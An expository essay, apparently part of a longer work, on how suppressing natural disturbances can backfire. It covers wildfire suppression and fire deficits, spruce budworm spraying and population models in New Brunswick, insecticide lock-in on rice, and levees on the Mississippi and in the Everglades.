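Progressive suppression is a more specific version of Holling and Meffe's golden rule, because it keeps mild fire and removes some of the extremes. Kreider and colleagues concede that it is not always practical or safe, and that it becomes harder as the climate dries and people build more homes in places that burn. They think that just making ordinary suppression less aggressive would greatly reduce the bias.

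### How much fire is missing

*A fire deficit persists across diverse North American forests* (Parks, Guiterman and colleagues, 2025) compares fire scars from 1,851 sites in the United States and Canada with maps of fires from 1984 to 2022. At their pre-1880 rate, the sites would have burned 4,346 times in those 39 years. They burned 989 times, 23 percent of that number.

In 2020, a record year for fire in the western United States, 6 percent of the sites burned. That was the same share as in an average year before 1880, and well below the 29 percent that burned in 1748.

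The true deficit at these sites is probably larger. Parks and colleagues counted a site as burned if it touched the mapped area of a modern fire, even if the flames missed it, while scars record only some of the old fires. But the sites do not represent the whole continent, because scars form where trees survive fire, and so most of the sample comes from forests that burned often and lightly. Parks and colleagues attribute the deficit to the end of traditional burning and to land development, as well as to suppression.

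Researchers disagree about whether severe fire has become too common, which is a separate question from whether fire overall has become too rare. *Are High-Severity Fires Burning at Much Higher Rates Recently than Historically* estimated how long severe fire would take to burn an area equal to all the dry forest in the western United States. At the rates of 1984 to 2012, it would take 1,045 years in dry pine forest and 875 years in dry mixed-conifer forest. Historical estimates ranged from 217 to 849 years, which suggests that severe fire had become slightly too rare.

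At the rate of the past 30 years, severe fire would cover an area equal to the Jemez landscape in only about 118 years. This is compatible with the regional finding, because a regional average can hide rapid losses in a few places. The Jemez is a striking example of forest loss, so it is better evidence of what can happen than of what is typical. The regional figures also end in 2012 and omit more than a decade of later fires.

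### Dividing the blame between fuel and climate

The climate has become warmer and drier while fuel has built up, so either could have made fires more severe. Comparing places that burn under similar weather but with different amounts of fuel can help separate the two effects. Breakthrough Journal cites a 2024 review of studies in western forests, which found that thinning, planned burning and similar treatments reduced wildfire severity by roughly 62 to 72 percent. It also cites a 2025 study in which planned burning reduced severity by an average of 16 percent during California's 2020 fires. This is good evidence that fuel matters, although the places agencies choose to treat may differ from untreated places in other ways.

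Sean Parks also led a 2018 study, *High-severity fire*, which used statistical models to explain where forests in 19 western regions burned severely. On average, living vegetation had 53 percent of the influence in the models, weather during the fire 23 percent, climate 14 percent and terrain 10 percent. These figures concern why some places burned more severely than others, so they don't show that fuel caused most of the increase in severity, though they are sometimes read that way.

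Climate is a stronger explanation for the total area burned. In 2016, John Abatzoglou and Park Williams estimated that human-caused climate change had nearly doubled the forest area burned in the western United States between 1984 and 2015.

If fuel buildup and a drying climate multiply each other's effects, no study can divide the blame between them exactly. Suppose that either alone would double the area of severe fire and both together would quadruple it. If the original area is one unit, then of the three units added, one comes from fuel, one from drying, and one occurs only when both are present. Removing either cause would halve the area of severe fire, so an agency has good reason to reduce fuel even if the climate is equally to blame.

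### Shrubland on both sides of a border

Chaparral, a dense shrubland, grows on both sides of the border between southern California and Baja California, but Mexican authorities did much less to fight fires. In 1983, the geographer Richard Minnich compared the two sides using satellite images from 1972 to 1980. About the same amount of chaparral burned on each side, but southern California had fewer and larger fires. He argued that many small fires in Baja California had left a patchwork of young and old shrubs, and that the young patches stopped later fires from spreading. In southern California, suppression had removed the patchwork, so fires that escaped in severe weather could spread much farther.

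Jon Keeley, C. J. Fotheringham and Marco Morais replied in 1999 with California's fire records since 1910. The number of fires and the area burned had not declined, and fires had not become larger. Large fires did not depend on old shrubs. Keeley and his colleagues suggested that a growing population had started more fires and that suppression had roughly offset the increase.

Each comparison has weaknesses. Minnich's two regions differ in land use and perhaps in their winds, and nine years is a short time for shrubs that can go decades between fires. Keeley and colleagues followed one region for much longer, but their records start after people began fighting fires, and the early ones may be less complete.

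The two sides agree, though, that suppression has not reduced the total area of chaparral that burns. The shrubs therefore can't have become much older on average, and fuel can't have built up as it did in the Jemez. The two sides still disagree about whether a patchwork of shrubs of different ages would stop large fires. Minnich may be right about moderate weather, but the most destructive fires burn in strong, dry winds, and the finding that these fires do not need old shrubs counts against him.

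Frequent fire kept dry pine forest open and grassy, but chaparral is shrubland that normally burns from the ground to the tops of the shrubs and then grows back from sprouts or seed. If fires come too often, the shrubs can't recover in time and grasses may replace them. Preventing fires may therefore protect the native vegetation in much of southern California.

### Forests that were never meant to burn lightly

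High-elevation forests of spruce and fir are usually too cool and damp to burn, however much fuel they hold. They may go a century or more without a large fire, and then burn severely in a rare drought. A few decades of suppression make little difference to these forests because they already had plenty of fuel. Wion and colleagues note that severe fire is also natural in many lodgepole pine forests, where some cones stay shut until heat opens them.

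In 1988, fires burned 1.2 million acres in and near Yellowstone, much of it lodgepole pine. Tree-ring research by William Romme and Don Despain found that fires of similar extent had burned there around the early eighteenth century, long before fire suppression began. Many people nonetheless blamed suppression for the 1988 fires.

In parts of the eastern United States, keeping fire out has made forests less flammable. Parks and colleagues describe how trees that tolerate shade but not fire moved into oak and pine woodland, where their shade and damp litter make it harder for fire to spread. Sites in eastern temperate forests burned 14 percent as often as before 1880, a larger fire deficit than in the western mountains. The size of the deficit therefore does not show how dangerous a forest has become. These forests can still burn severely in a drought, as some in the southern Appalachians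 did in 2016, and flammable shrubs have spread in other eastern forests.

### Illilouette Creek

Since the early 1970s, the National Park Service has let many lightning fires burn in Yosemite's Illilouette Creek basin. The forest had gone without most of its fires for about a century. Because the policy lasted for decades, researchers could measure what happens when managers restore the variation they had removed.

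Gabrielle Boisramé and colleagues reported in 2017 that forty years of these fires had reduced the basin's forest cover by 22 percent, while shrubland had grown by 24 percent and meadows had tripled in area. The ground appeared much wetter where dense meadow had replaced forest. The share of rain and snow that ran off into the creek stayed stable or rose after 1973, while it fell in nearby basins that had not burned.

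The fires also limited one another. In a 2009 study of 19 of them, Brandon Collins and colleagues found that a fire rarely entered ground burned within the previous nine years unless the weather was extreme. The proportion of burned land in each severity class stayed fairly steady from decade to decade, even though severe fire was increasing across the Sierra Nevada as a whole.

This is unusually direct evidence for the golden rule, but it comes from one remote basin with no town in it. A manager who wanted timber might count the lost forest as damage. The water results depend partly on comparing a few basins that may differ in other ways.

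The policy may not continue. Park superintendents no longer decide how to respond to fires in their own parks, according to KVPR's *Two firefighters died fighting a Yosemite wildfire* (2026). The response to Yosemite's Dome Fire in September 2026 involved more than 1,000 people and 17 helicopters, and two pilots died when their helicopter crashed.

### What the fire record confirms

The evidence supports the ecological half of the pathology in dry conifer forest that used to burn every few years. Fuel is the slow variable there, and severe fires in the Jemez have done damage with no known match in five centuries. Thinning, planned burning (which AI may make easier to plan) and the fires at Illilouette Creek all reduce the danger, as we would expect if a lack of fire helped to cause it. The case for a threshold is strongest where fire clears patches too wide for seeds to cross.

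The same argument does not apply to chaparral or high-elevation forest, where suppression has not changed the fuel enough to explain the large fires. In damp eastern forests, suppression can even make large fires less likely.

The forest around Canada's northern towns is harder to classify. Severe crown fires are natural there, so suppression did not create them. But *Fire deficit increases wildfire risk for many communities* found that most of these towns have unusually little recently burned forest nearby. Putting out fires close to a town may therefore keep older, more flammable forest where it is most dangerous. Whether younger forest would protect the town depends on how well a recent burn stops a fire in extreme weather, which Minnich and Keeley disagreed about.

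## Insect spraying and the spruce budworm

Pest control might fail in a similar way to putting out small fires, which leaves more fuel for the next large one. Killing an insect that eats trees leaves more trees for it to eat. New Brunswick, Canada, began spraying its forests against the spruce budworm in 1951, and the results strongly influenced Holling's thinking.

### Saving the trees but keeping the budworm

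Budworm caterpillars eat the needles of balsam fir and, to a lesser extent, spruce. Between outbreaks they are so rare that surveyors can hardly find them. Their numbers can then grow a thousandfold or more in three or four years, and much of the mature fir dies. *A Case Study of Forest Ecosystem/Pest Management* (Holling, Dantzig and colleagues, 1975) used tree-ring studies to count four outbreaks since 1770, each lasting 7 to 16 years, with 34 to 72 years between them. *Paradigms in Eastern Spruce Budworm* (Pureswaran, Johns and colleagues, 2016) reports at least eight outbreak cycles in eastern Canada since 1700, with roughly 25 to 40 years between peaks.

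Budworm outbreaks badly hurt pulp mills, but they also keep the forest mixed. Fir crowds out spruce and birch when the budworm is scarce. The caterpillars damage fir the most and leave birch alone, so an outbreak gives the other trees a chance to grow.

By the early 1950s, New Brunswick's fir had matured and a budworm outbreak had begun. Spraying kept most of the trees alive, but according to Holling and colleagues, it also kept the forest on the verge of an outbreak over a considerably larger area than before. Previously, the caterpillars had become rare again after killing the older trees, but now enough of them survived each year to keep the infestation going, feeding on the trees that spraying had saved.

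In *Lessons for Ecological Policy Design* (1979), Clark, Jones and Holling reproduced this pattern in a simulation of the province. They took the biological numbers from independent data and applied the historical rules for logging and spraying, which covered an average of 20 percent of the area. The simulated forest slowly deteriorated under a persistent, moderate infestation, much as the real one did between 1953 and 1975. They also suspected that the spraying had affected Newfoundland, where outbreaks used to be extremely rare but moderate infestations had become more common, perhaps because moths were arriving from the sprayed mainland.

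The province now depended on the insecticide working every year. The budworm might become resistant, crews might mix or apply the spray badly, or a court might restrict its use. Spraying became a political liability in the 1970s, after new findings about its side effects and court decisions about who was responsible for them.

### A model with two budworm levels

Ludwig, Jones and Holling (1978), in *Qualitative Analysis of Insect Outbreak Systems*, explained the outbreaks with a short equation. With the units chosen to remove unnecessary constants, it is

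$$\frac{dx}{dt}=Rx\left(1-\frac{x}{Q}\right)-\frac{x^2}{1+x^2}$$

The left-hand side is the rate at which the budworm population changes. The other parts are as follows:

- x is the number of caterpillars per branch. One unit is the density at which birds and other predators eat at half their maximum rate, which Ludwig and colleagues put at about 1.1 caterpillars per branch.
- Rx is how fast the budworm would multiply with unlimited food and no predators. R compares the budworm's growth rate with the amount that predators can eat.
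- Q is the largest number of caterpillars that the foliage can feed. The factor (1 − x/Q) slows growth as food runs short and stops it when x reaches Q.
- The last term is the number of caterpillars that predators eat. When caterpillars are rare, doubling their number roughly quadruples this term, because birds start to look for them. When caterpillars are common, the term levels off near 1, because each bird can eat only so much and the number of birds is limited.

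Budworm numbers stay the same when growth equals predation. If Q is 10 and R is 0.5, this happens at densities of 0.68, 2 and 7.32, as well as at zero. At x = 2, growth is 0.5 × 2 × 0.8 = 0.8, and predation is 4/5, which is also 0.8. This balance is unstable, because a population that moves away from 2 keeps moving away. At x = 1, predators eat 0.5 while growth adds only 0.45, so the population falls to 0.68. At x = 3, growth adds 1.05 and predators eat only 0.9, so the population rises to 7.32. A population that starts below 2 therefore settles at the low level, where predators hold it, and one that starts above 2 settles at the high level, where food limits it.

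R depends on the slow variable, the growth of the forest. As the forest matures, it grows more branches, and the same birds have more foliage to search. R rises in proportion to the branch area and reaches about 1 in a fully grown forest. The table shows how the balance points change as R rises, still with Q = 10. Its last column shows how many extra caterpillars spraying would have to kill to keep the population at 0.68.

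| R | Low level | Threshold | High level | Extra deaths needed, relative to predation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.32 | – | – | None |
| 0.5 | 0.68 | 2 | 7.32 | None |
| 0.6 | – | – | 7.93 | 20 percent |
| 0.8 | – | – | 8.56 | 60 percent |
| 1.0 | – | – | 8.89 | 100 percent |

When R reaches about 0.56, the low level and the threshold merge and disappear, and without spraying the budworm then increases until food limits it. The high level disappears only when R falls below about 0.38, so the budworm stays abundant until it has destroyed enough foliage to bring R that low. The same kind of hysteresis keeps a lake turbid after its nutrients fall.

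Suppose an agency holds x at 0.68 while the forest matures. At first, spraying only supplements predation, and the agency could stop with little effect. Once R passes 0.56, it has to spray every year and kill more and more caterpillars. By the time R reaches 1, spraying must kill as many caterpillars as the predators do. Someone counting caterpillars would see no change, because x is still 0.68. If the agency then stops spraying, x climbs to about 8.9.

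The delay makes the damage worse in this example. An unsprayed forest reaches its outbreak at R = 0.56 and has to lose about 31 percent of its branch area to bring R down to 0.38. The sprayed forest starts from R = 1 and has to lose about 62 percent.

These percentages depend heavily on Q, which Ludwig and colleagues estimated at about 300 rather than 10. With that value, the high level lasts until R falls to about 0.013, so an outbreak would destroy nearly all the branches with or without spraying. Spraying would still leave more timber at risk, but it would also have given the mills decades of wood. The model therefore explains the danger of stopping more clearly than it shows that starting was a mistake.

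It also explains how the forest can survive a permanent infestation. Ludwig and colleagues compared the energy that caterpillars take from the trees with the energy that the trees produce. They estimated the ratio at 0.71 at the budworm's maximum density, and calculated that the trees can survive only if the ratio stays below 0.25. Spraying therefore has to keep the budworm below about 35 percent of its maximum density, which still leaves many caterpillars alive. They identified this outcome with the "perpetual outbreak" in New Brunswick.

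### Computing the best policy

For the 1975 study, Holling worked with George Dantzig, a founder of mathematical optimisation, to find out when New Brunswick should spray and when it should cut. They divided the forest into 265 sites. Ideally, they would have tracked 107 quantities at each site, including 70 age classes of fir and 30 of spruce, but this would have required 28,355 state variables.

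Holling and colleagues used dynamic programming, which works backwards from the future to find the best action in every possible situation. The number of situations grows exponentially with the number of variables, so 20 variables with ten possible values each would produce a hundred billion billion combinations. They therefore made two large simplifications. They ignored the movement of budworm between sites, and they used a simple objective, such as long-term timber profit. This allowed them to consider one tree at a time and describe it by its age, its stress and the number of budworm eggs on it.

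Suppose the owner always cuts a tree by age 60, when its timber is worth $50. At 59 the timber is worth $46, and the cleared ground is worth $5 for the next tree, so cutting now is worth $51. If the tree is sure to survive another year, waiting is worth $55 next year, or $52.25 today at a discount rate of 5 percent, so the owner should wait.

Now suppose the budworm reduces the tree's chance of surviving to 70 percent. Waiting is then worth only $38. If spraying raises the chance of survival to 98 percent and costs $1, spraying is worth $50.30, so cutting immediately is the best choice. If spraying costs only 20 cents, it is worth $51.10 and becomes the best choice. Repeating this calculation for younger and younger trees gives a table that shows whether to spray, cut or do nothing.

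The calculation leaves out the fact that a surviving tree may feed caterpillars that later fly to other trees. Holling and colleagues knew that their solutions were not truly optimal, so they planned to test each one in the full simulation and adjust it with the help of managers and others with an interest in the forest.

They chose five objectives that covered a wide range, without treating any of them as the right one:

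1. Maximise profit without limits.
2. Maximise profit within the capacity of the existing mills.
3. Add recreation to the second objective.
4. Minimise the budworm by means other than the existing spraying.
5. Turn the boom and bust over time into variety across the landscape, with the budworm helping to manage the forest.

The last objective resembles Holling and Meffe's later golden rule. It would let outbreaks continue, but in different stands at different times, so that some stands were always dying while others recovered. The mills could then get a steady supply of wood from the forest as a whole.

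Holling and colleagues also developed three kinds of "resilience indicators" to assess how each policy would cope with surprises. The first measured unused resources that would leave managers with options in an emergency. The second measured how close the forest was to a threshold. For the third, they deliberately made a policy fail in the simulation and recorded what happened to its benefits. For example, they might stop all spraying in year 40 and track the supply of timber. The third indicator is a practical test because it measures dependence on control before control fails in a real forest. But by 1979, Clark and colleagues still considered the indicators only partly developed and published no lessons from them.

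In Clark and colleagues' simulation, rules from dynamic programming, adjusted to the province's mills and spraying limits, controlled the outbreak. But the rules still required spraying an average of 25 percent of the area each year. The researchers then tried two changes based on their understanding of the thresholds.

In the first, loggers cut older trees before the forest became mature enough for an outbreak to start by itself. Average spraying fell to 2 percent, but the early cutting left less timber for later, so unemployment was erratic and generally high. In the second, managers helped the predators slightly, for example with a virus that killed an extra 25 percent of older caterpillars. They used it only where the budworm was still scarce and the forest was approaching the danger point. This almost eliminated spraying after the first outbreak, without job losses.

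Four people in New Brunswick had described what they wanted from the forest, and Clark and colleagues scored the policies on how well they met those wishes over 100 years. Scores can be compared only within a column.

| Policy | Senior civil servant | Environmental official | Academic consultant | Labour adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Historical management | 97 | 75 | 84 | 31 |
| Adjusted optimal rules | 89 | 67 | 82 | 33 |
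| Earlier cutting | 84 | 78 | 71 | 32 |
| Help for predators | 94 | 80 | 85 | 37 |

Three of the four ranked helping the predators first, but the civil servant, whose job was to judge the benefits to the province as a whole, preferred historical management. A person could therefore understand the alternatives and still reasonably prefer the old policy.

The choice also depended on how much people cared about the future. The table uses a discount rate of 5 percent a year, as officials had requested. But when interviewers asked them to choose between present and future benefits, their answers all implied rates of at least 10 percent, and most were close to 20. A loss of $100 in fifty years counts as about $9 today at 5 percent, but only about one cent at 20 percent. The same officials insisted on a healthy forest for posterity, but if they acted on the higher rate, they would keep spraying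 even while fully accepting Holling's forecast.

These results depend on the accuracy of the simulation, and nobody had shown that a virus could do what the simulation assumed. The scores also left out the cost of carrying out each policy. Norton and Holling (1977), in *Proceedings of a Conference on Pest Management*, report that agencies in two provinces adopted the general approach for setting research priorities and comparing options. This suggests that the agencies were willing to reconsider their methods, although the report comes from the group that developed the approach.

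### Royama's objection

Helping predators makes sense as a policy only if predators hold the budworm at a low level until the forest matures. Royama (1984), in *Population Dynamics of the Spruce Budworm Choristoneura Fumiferana*, rejected that premise. He reanalysed data from the Green River Project, a long study in northern New Brunswick that had also supplied much of the evidence for Holling's models. In his account, budworm numbers rise and fall continuously in a cycle averaging about 35 years, with no separate low and high equilibria.

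Such a cycle can arise when natural enemies respond late. Suppose wasps lay their eggs in caterpillars. A year with many caterpillars produces more wasps the next year, and the wasps keep increasing until caterpillars become scarce. Most of the wasps then die for lack of hosts, and the caterpillars slowly recover. The cycle does not depend on either population crossing a threshold or on the forest reaching a particular age.

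Royama attributed the budworm's main cycle to the deaths of older larvae from parasites, probably disease, and a group of unknown causes that he called "the fifth agent". Many larvae had died without clear symptoms as the population declined in the late 1950s. He concluded that birds, weather and food shortage did not cause the cycle. This contradicts the model by Ludwig and colleagues, in which predators stop the budworm population's growth at low densities and food shortage stops it at high ones.

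He also rejected the idea that outbreaks start in a few places and spread as moths fly outwards. He argued that moths can speed up an outbreak where the population is already growing, but can't start one. Outbreaks look as if they are spreading because some populations reach high numbers slightly before their neighbours. Populations far apart can rise and fall together if they share weather, even if the weather has no cycle.

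Royama's explanation also has a gap, because he could not identify the most important cause of death. According to Pureswaran and colleagues, later studies of the 1980s outbreak supported his main claim but found that the condition of the trees mattered more than he had thought. They also describe newer research on how outbreaks begin, which suggests that when budworm are very rare, they may have trouble finding mates, and natural enemies may kill too large a share of them. A population might then stay small until moths arrive from elsewhere, so there may be something like a threshold after all. Pureswaran and colleagues found that more than 65 years of intensive research had not produced a broad consensus.

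The timing of outbreaks does not settle the matter either. Outbreaks come every 35 to 40 years, while forests often take more than 70 years to regenerate. This gap would show that forest growth can't be the whole explanation if outbreaks required a mature forest, but Ludwig and colleagues' model allows an outbreak when R reaches about 0.5, well before the forest is fully grown.

If Royama is right, the case against spraying is weaker. In Ludwig and colleagues' model, a mature forest keeps producing budworm for as long as it stands, so spraying has no natural end. In Royama's account, natural enemies will eventually reduce the budworm population, and an agency only has to keep the trees alive until then. New Brunswick's budworm population did crash in the early 1990s. If much of the sprayed forest still had plenty of foliage then, natural enemies are a likelier explanation for the crash than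 lack of food.

Spraying could still do harm if budworm numbers follow Royama's cycle. If parasites and disease spread best among crowded caterpillars, thinning them out might help the survivors and delay the decline. Protecting old fir also leaves more of the budworm's favourite food for the next outbreak. The agency would have to weigh these harms against the timber saved, but they would not force it to keep spraying forever.

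### Treating hot spots before they spread

Since 2014, New Brunswick has tried to prevent an outbreak instead of protecting trees during one. *Spruce Budworm L2 Mapping* (Government of New Brunswick, 2026) describes how crews count the caterpillars that spend the winter on branches and researchers map the counts. Aircraft then spray places where the population is still small but rising. *2025 Maine Spruce Budworm Update* (Kanoti, 2025) contrasts this early intervention with foliage protection, in which an agency waits for damage and then sprays the most valuable stands.

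Both strategies now use either Btk, a bacterial insecticide, or tebufenozide, a synthetic version of a hormone that makes insects moult. These products target caterpillars, unlike the older chemicals that killed many kinds of insect.

Early intervention relies on a threshold below which predators reduce the budworm population to a low equilibrium. In the example with Q = 10 and R = 0.5, reducing x from 3 to 1 would be enough. The same treatment would fail in a forest where R was 0.8, because the low equilibrium would no longer exist. Pureswaran and colleagues therefore link early intervention to the theory of multiple equilibria and foliage protection to Royama's cycle.

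In early results from research led by emeritus professor David MacLean, the University of New Brunswick reported that budworm numbers across northern New Brunswick fell by more than 90 percent in 2018. Surveyors found about 500 hectares of defoliation in the province that year, compared with more than 2.5 million hectares in the neighbouring part of Quebec. Crews treated 220,000 hectares in 2018 and expected to treat about 10,000 in 2019.

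The gap has since widened. Forest Protection Limited, the company that does the spraying, puts defoliation below 5,000 hectares in New Brunswick and above 13 million hectares in neighbouring provinces. The federal government budgeted up to $74 million for the work from 2018 to 2022, according to Natural Resources Canada's *Summary of the Joint Audit and Evaluation of the Spruce Budworm Early Intervention Strategy*. The spraying continues, and Natural Resources Canada's *EIS Phase 3 Insecticide Application Operations* records a grant of about $8.6 million for the six months to March 2026.

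Maine began its first large early treatments in 2025, on 241,416 acres. An article in the Bangor Daily News that favours the programme reports that budworm numbers fell by about 95 percent at treated sites. Hot spots shrank from more than 300,000 acres to about 83,000 by the following winter. According to the Maine Monitor, crews treated another 70,000 acres in June 2026, but researchers will not know the results until late winter.

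These figures are encouraging, but Quebec is a poor comparison. It also sprays, about 2 million acres in one recent year according to the Bangor Daily News, so the comparison is between two kinds of spraying. Its outbreak began in 2006, eight years before New Brunswick's programme, and already covered millions of hectares when that programme started, so the two places may have been at different points in the cycle. Most of the reports also come from people who run or support the treatments.

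The 2018 fall in budworm numbers in New Brunswick is also hard to interpret, because crews treated only part of the northern forest but numbers fell by more than 90 percent across the whole region. Either the hot spots held most of the budworm, or something besides insecticide was killing the insects. Researchers could find out by treating a random half of many similar hot spots, then comparing both the hot spots and the forest around them. Officials might understandably refuse to leave the other half untreated.

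Nova Scotia provides a rough comparison of this kind. Parks Canada declined early intervention in Cape Breton Highlands National Park, and until recently the budworm had affected only areas inside the park. In May 2026, the Government of Nova Scotia (2026) announced spraying on about 1,200 hectares in the nearby Pleasant Bay area. The budworm may have spread out of the park, as supporters of early intervention would expect, or its numbers may have risen outside the park a little later for the same reasons they rose inside it.

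Even if early intervention works as well as its supporters claim, it might produce the pathology. It prevents the outbreaks that used to kill old fir, so the slow variable keeps increasing unless logging or other disturbances limit it. Like the screwworm barrier, the treatment has to continue as long as insects can arrive from elsewhere. But it depends on counting caterpillars every year, so it is harder for the agency to neglect monitoring while carrying out the policy.

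The two theories predict different needs for spraying. If Ludwig and colleagues are right, hot spots should return faster and need more spraying as the fir matures, even if few moths arrive. If Royama is right, the need for treatment should fall once the regional cycle turns down, whatever the age of the trees. Twelve years of treatment are too few to show which theory is right, but the province already collects much of the information it would need to find out.

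### Killing the pest's enemies

Spraying can also cause a pest problem without any build-up of food. In Ludwig and colleagues' equation, R depends on predators as well as branches, and it doubles if predators can eat only half as much. In the example with Q = 10 and R = 0.5, if predators could eat about 11 percent less, R would rise to 0.56 and the low level would disappear, even if the forest had not grown. Clark and colleagues worried about this because insecticides could kill birds or destroy their food. When they removed most predation from their simulation, the forest stayed permanently young, and moderate numbers of budworm rose and fell every 12 to 16 years.

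The clearest real example is the brown planthopper, a small insect that sucks sap from rice plants and can turn whole fields brown. Severe outbreaks hit Indonesia in the 1970s and again in the mid-1980s, while the government was heavily subsidising insecticides. The insecticides killed many planthoppers, but also the spiders and predatory bugs that ate them. Spray hardly reaches planthopper eggs, which lie inside the plant, so the young hatched into fields with few predators. Farmers who responded by spraying again kept the predators away.

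In 1996, the ecologist William Settle and his colleagues explained why unsprayed rice fields in Java usually have so many predators. Early in the season, flooded fields are full of midges and other harmless insects that feed on plankton and rotting plants. Predators eat these first and are already numerous when the planthoppers begin to multiply. When Settle and his colleagues tested this explanation by adding organic matter to some plots, both the harmless insects and the predators increased.

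An early spray does more damage than a farmer would guess because it can kill both the predators and the insects that sustain them, such as midges. Midges have no obvious connection with the harvest, so a manager who tracked only planthoppers and rice would have no reason to protect them.

Settle and colleagues found a similar problem with planting large areas at the same time and then leaving them dry for months. Officials had encouraged simultaneous planting to deprive pests of food between crops, but it could also deprive predators and delay their return, leaving the next crop more exposed to pests.

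This strongly supports the suppression path in Cox's version of the theory, in which managers remove a function they did not know they needed. It fits the idea of a slow variable much less well. The predators disappear within days of spraying and can return within a season or so, and the harm comes from the method of control rather than from having fewer planthoppers. A method that killed only planthoppers would avoid much of that harm. The screwworm campaign largely avoided it because sterile screwworm flies mate only with other screwworms.

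### Lock-in to pesticides

Farmers often keep using insecticides even though these can make pests worse. In 1996, the economists Robin Cowan and Philip Gunby explained why. They considered an alternative called integrated pest management, which relies on natural enemies, careful monitoring and farming methods that discourage pests, with chemicals as a backup. It can work better than routine spraying but still fail to replace it.

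One reason is that each farmer's decision to spray affects the neighbours. Spray drifts across field boundaries, and predators that leave an unsprayed field may die in the next one. Suppose a farmer who sprays earns $100 per hectare whatever the neighbours do. A farmer who relies on natural enemies earns $80 if all the neighbours spray and $120 if none do, with income rising steadily as fewer of them spray. If everyone sprays, nobody gains by stopping alone, though all would earn 20 percent more if they stopped together. A farmer gains by stopping only after more than half of the neighbours have stopped.

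Experience makes the problem worse, because with each year of spraying, farmers, advisers and manufacturers learn more about chemicals and nothing about managing natural enemies. Integrated pest management also takes more knowledge, and its results look uncertain to a farmer who has never tried it. Spraying can therefore stay dominant just by having been adopted first, even if a farmer choosing for an entire region would prefer integrated pest management.

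This kind of lock-in can occur without a central agency, a large bureaucracy or anyone who denies the evidence. It could persist even if every farmer in the example knew that the region would be better off without routine spraying. The example supports Cox's doubt that decentralisation would cure the pathology, because independent farmers can't coordinate a change.

A central decision can sometimes end the lock-in. In 1986, Indonesia banned 57 insecticides from use on rice, then phased out its insecticide subsidies and trained farmers to recognise and protect natural enemies of pests. Insecticide use fell sharply while rice production continued to grow. Because these measures overlapped, it is unclear how much the ban contributed.

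New Brunswick could not have copied this in the 1970s with the same confidence, because its forest as well as its mills had come to depend on spraying. Rice is replanted at least once a year and its predators recover quickly, so a failed experiment sets farmers back a season or two. If Ludwig and colleagues were right, a sudden ban in New Brunswick would have released the budworm into a mature forest that needed decades to regrow. Cutting the older fir first would have reduced the danger, but in Clark and colleagues' simulation that policy put people out of work.

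## Flood control

Levees, the banks that keep a river off the land beside it, stop small floods about as reliably as fire crews stop small fires. But they could make floods too large for them to hold worse in three ways. They narrow the river, which makes its floods peak higher. They keep the flood plain dry, so it loses the silt and wetlands that floods used to maintain. They also make the land look safe, so more people live and build there, which researchers call the levee effect.

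Solving one of these problems may not help with the others. Widening the channel, for example, lowers flood peaks but doesn't prevent suburban development behind the levee.

### Higher peaks on the Mississippi

A flood plain stores water. If a river spreads over 100 square kilometres to a depth of two metres, the land holds 200 million cubic metres, enough to reduce the flow by about 2,300 cubic metres a second for a day. Levees remove that storage and speed up the water, so more of it arrives downstream at once.

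It is hard to measure how much this matters on the lower Mississippi, because systematic flow records begin only in the late nineteenth century, about when federal flood control did. *Climatic control of Mississippi River flood hazard amplified by river engineering* (Munoz, Giosan and colleagues, 2018) extends the record back to about 1500, using tree rings and mud cores from three oxbow lakes, which are bends that the river has abandoned. A flood that spills into such a lake leaves coarser sediment than usual, and the larger the flood, the coarser the sediment, so the size of an old flood can be estimated by comparing its sediment with that of floods of known size. Tree rings also record floods, because a tree that stands in floodwater while it is growing forms abnormal wood that year.

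They then compared the 100-year flood, a flow that has a 1 percent chance of being exceeded in any year, before and after people transformed the river. It was 20 percent larger (± 7 percentage points) in 1897–2015 than in 1500–1800. To estimate climate's contribution, they worked out how floods before 1800 varied with a slow oscillation in the surface temperature of the North Atlantic. That relationship predicted an increase of only 5 percent (± 6 percentage points). They attributed the remaining three quarters of the increase to human activity, mainly river engineering.

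It is more certain that people contributed to the rise in flood size than that they caused three quarters of it. If the two errors are independent, the human share of the rise is 15 percentage points, give or take about 9. The ocean oscillation explained only 35 percent of the variation in the old floods, and the calculation counts any climate influence the oscillation did not capture as human. The human share also includes the effect of clearing land for farms, though Munoz and colleagues think farming mattered less because it had spread through the basin before the floods grew. They also compared modern gauge readings with old floods estimated from mud, so an error in converting mud measurements to flood sizes would look like a real change.

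Heine and Pinter's 2012 study of 203 river gauges in Illinois and Iowa found that levees raised flood levels considerably. *Flood teleconnections from levees undermine disaster resilience* describes how inland levees can raise the risk in unprotected communities some distance away. A town that raises its levee may therefore give its neighbours a reason to raise theirs, much as drifting insecticide gives farmers a reason to spray.

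The United States changed its approach after a crisis in 1927, when a flood overwhelmed a system that consisted almost entirely of levees. The government responded with more control, but of a less rigid kind. It enlarged the levees and added spillways that engineers can open to let out some of the river and relieve the pressure. The main levees held in 2011 during one of the largest floods since measurements began, although the flood still did $3.2 billion of damage.

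### Land that needs floods

The Mississippi built its delta out of silt, which compacts and sinks under its own weight. Floods used to add new layers on top. Levees now prevent most of that flooding, so the river carries most of its silt past the marshes and into the Gulf of Mexico. Louisiana has lost roughly 5,000 square kilometres of coastal land since the 1930s, which leaves New Orleans with less marsh to weaken a storm surge.

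Upstream dams that trap silt, canals that oil companies cut through the marshes, and a rising sea also contributed to this, along with the levees. But the height of the delta is a slow variable, like fuel in a forest. Floods kept it within limits until people stopped them, and for a long time nobody maintained it in another way.

Louisiana began building a channel, expected to cost about $3 billion, to let the river carry some silt into the marshes again, but cancelled the project in July 2025. Opponents had objected to the cost and to the damage that fresh water would do to oyster and shrimp fisheries, which had come to depend on saltier water. This is lock-in, but the fishermen's losses would have been real and immediate, while the benefits of new land would have taken decades to appear.

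### The Everglades

Water once spilled over the southern rim of Lake Okeechobee in Florida and flowed slowly through the Everglades to the sea in a shallow sheet dozens of miles wide. People began draining this wetland for farming in the nineteenth century. In 1928, a hurricane drove the lake over its low banks and killed at least 1,800 people. After more floods in 1947, Congress approved a large system of canals, levees and pumps. About half of the original wetland became farms and towns, and canals sent much of the remaining water directly to the coast.

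Flood control changed when water reached the marsh as well as how much, and the timing mattered most to the wading birds. Fish multiply across the marsh in the rainy season. When the water falls in the dry season, they are trapped in shrinking pools, where wood storks, ibises and egrets can catch enough to feed their chicks. If managers release water into the marsh at the wrong time, the fish scatter and the parents may abandon their nests. If too little water arrives in the first place, fewer fish grow.

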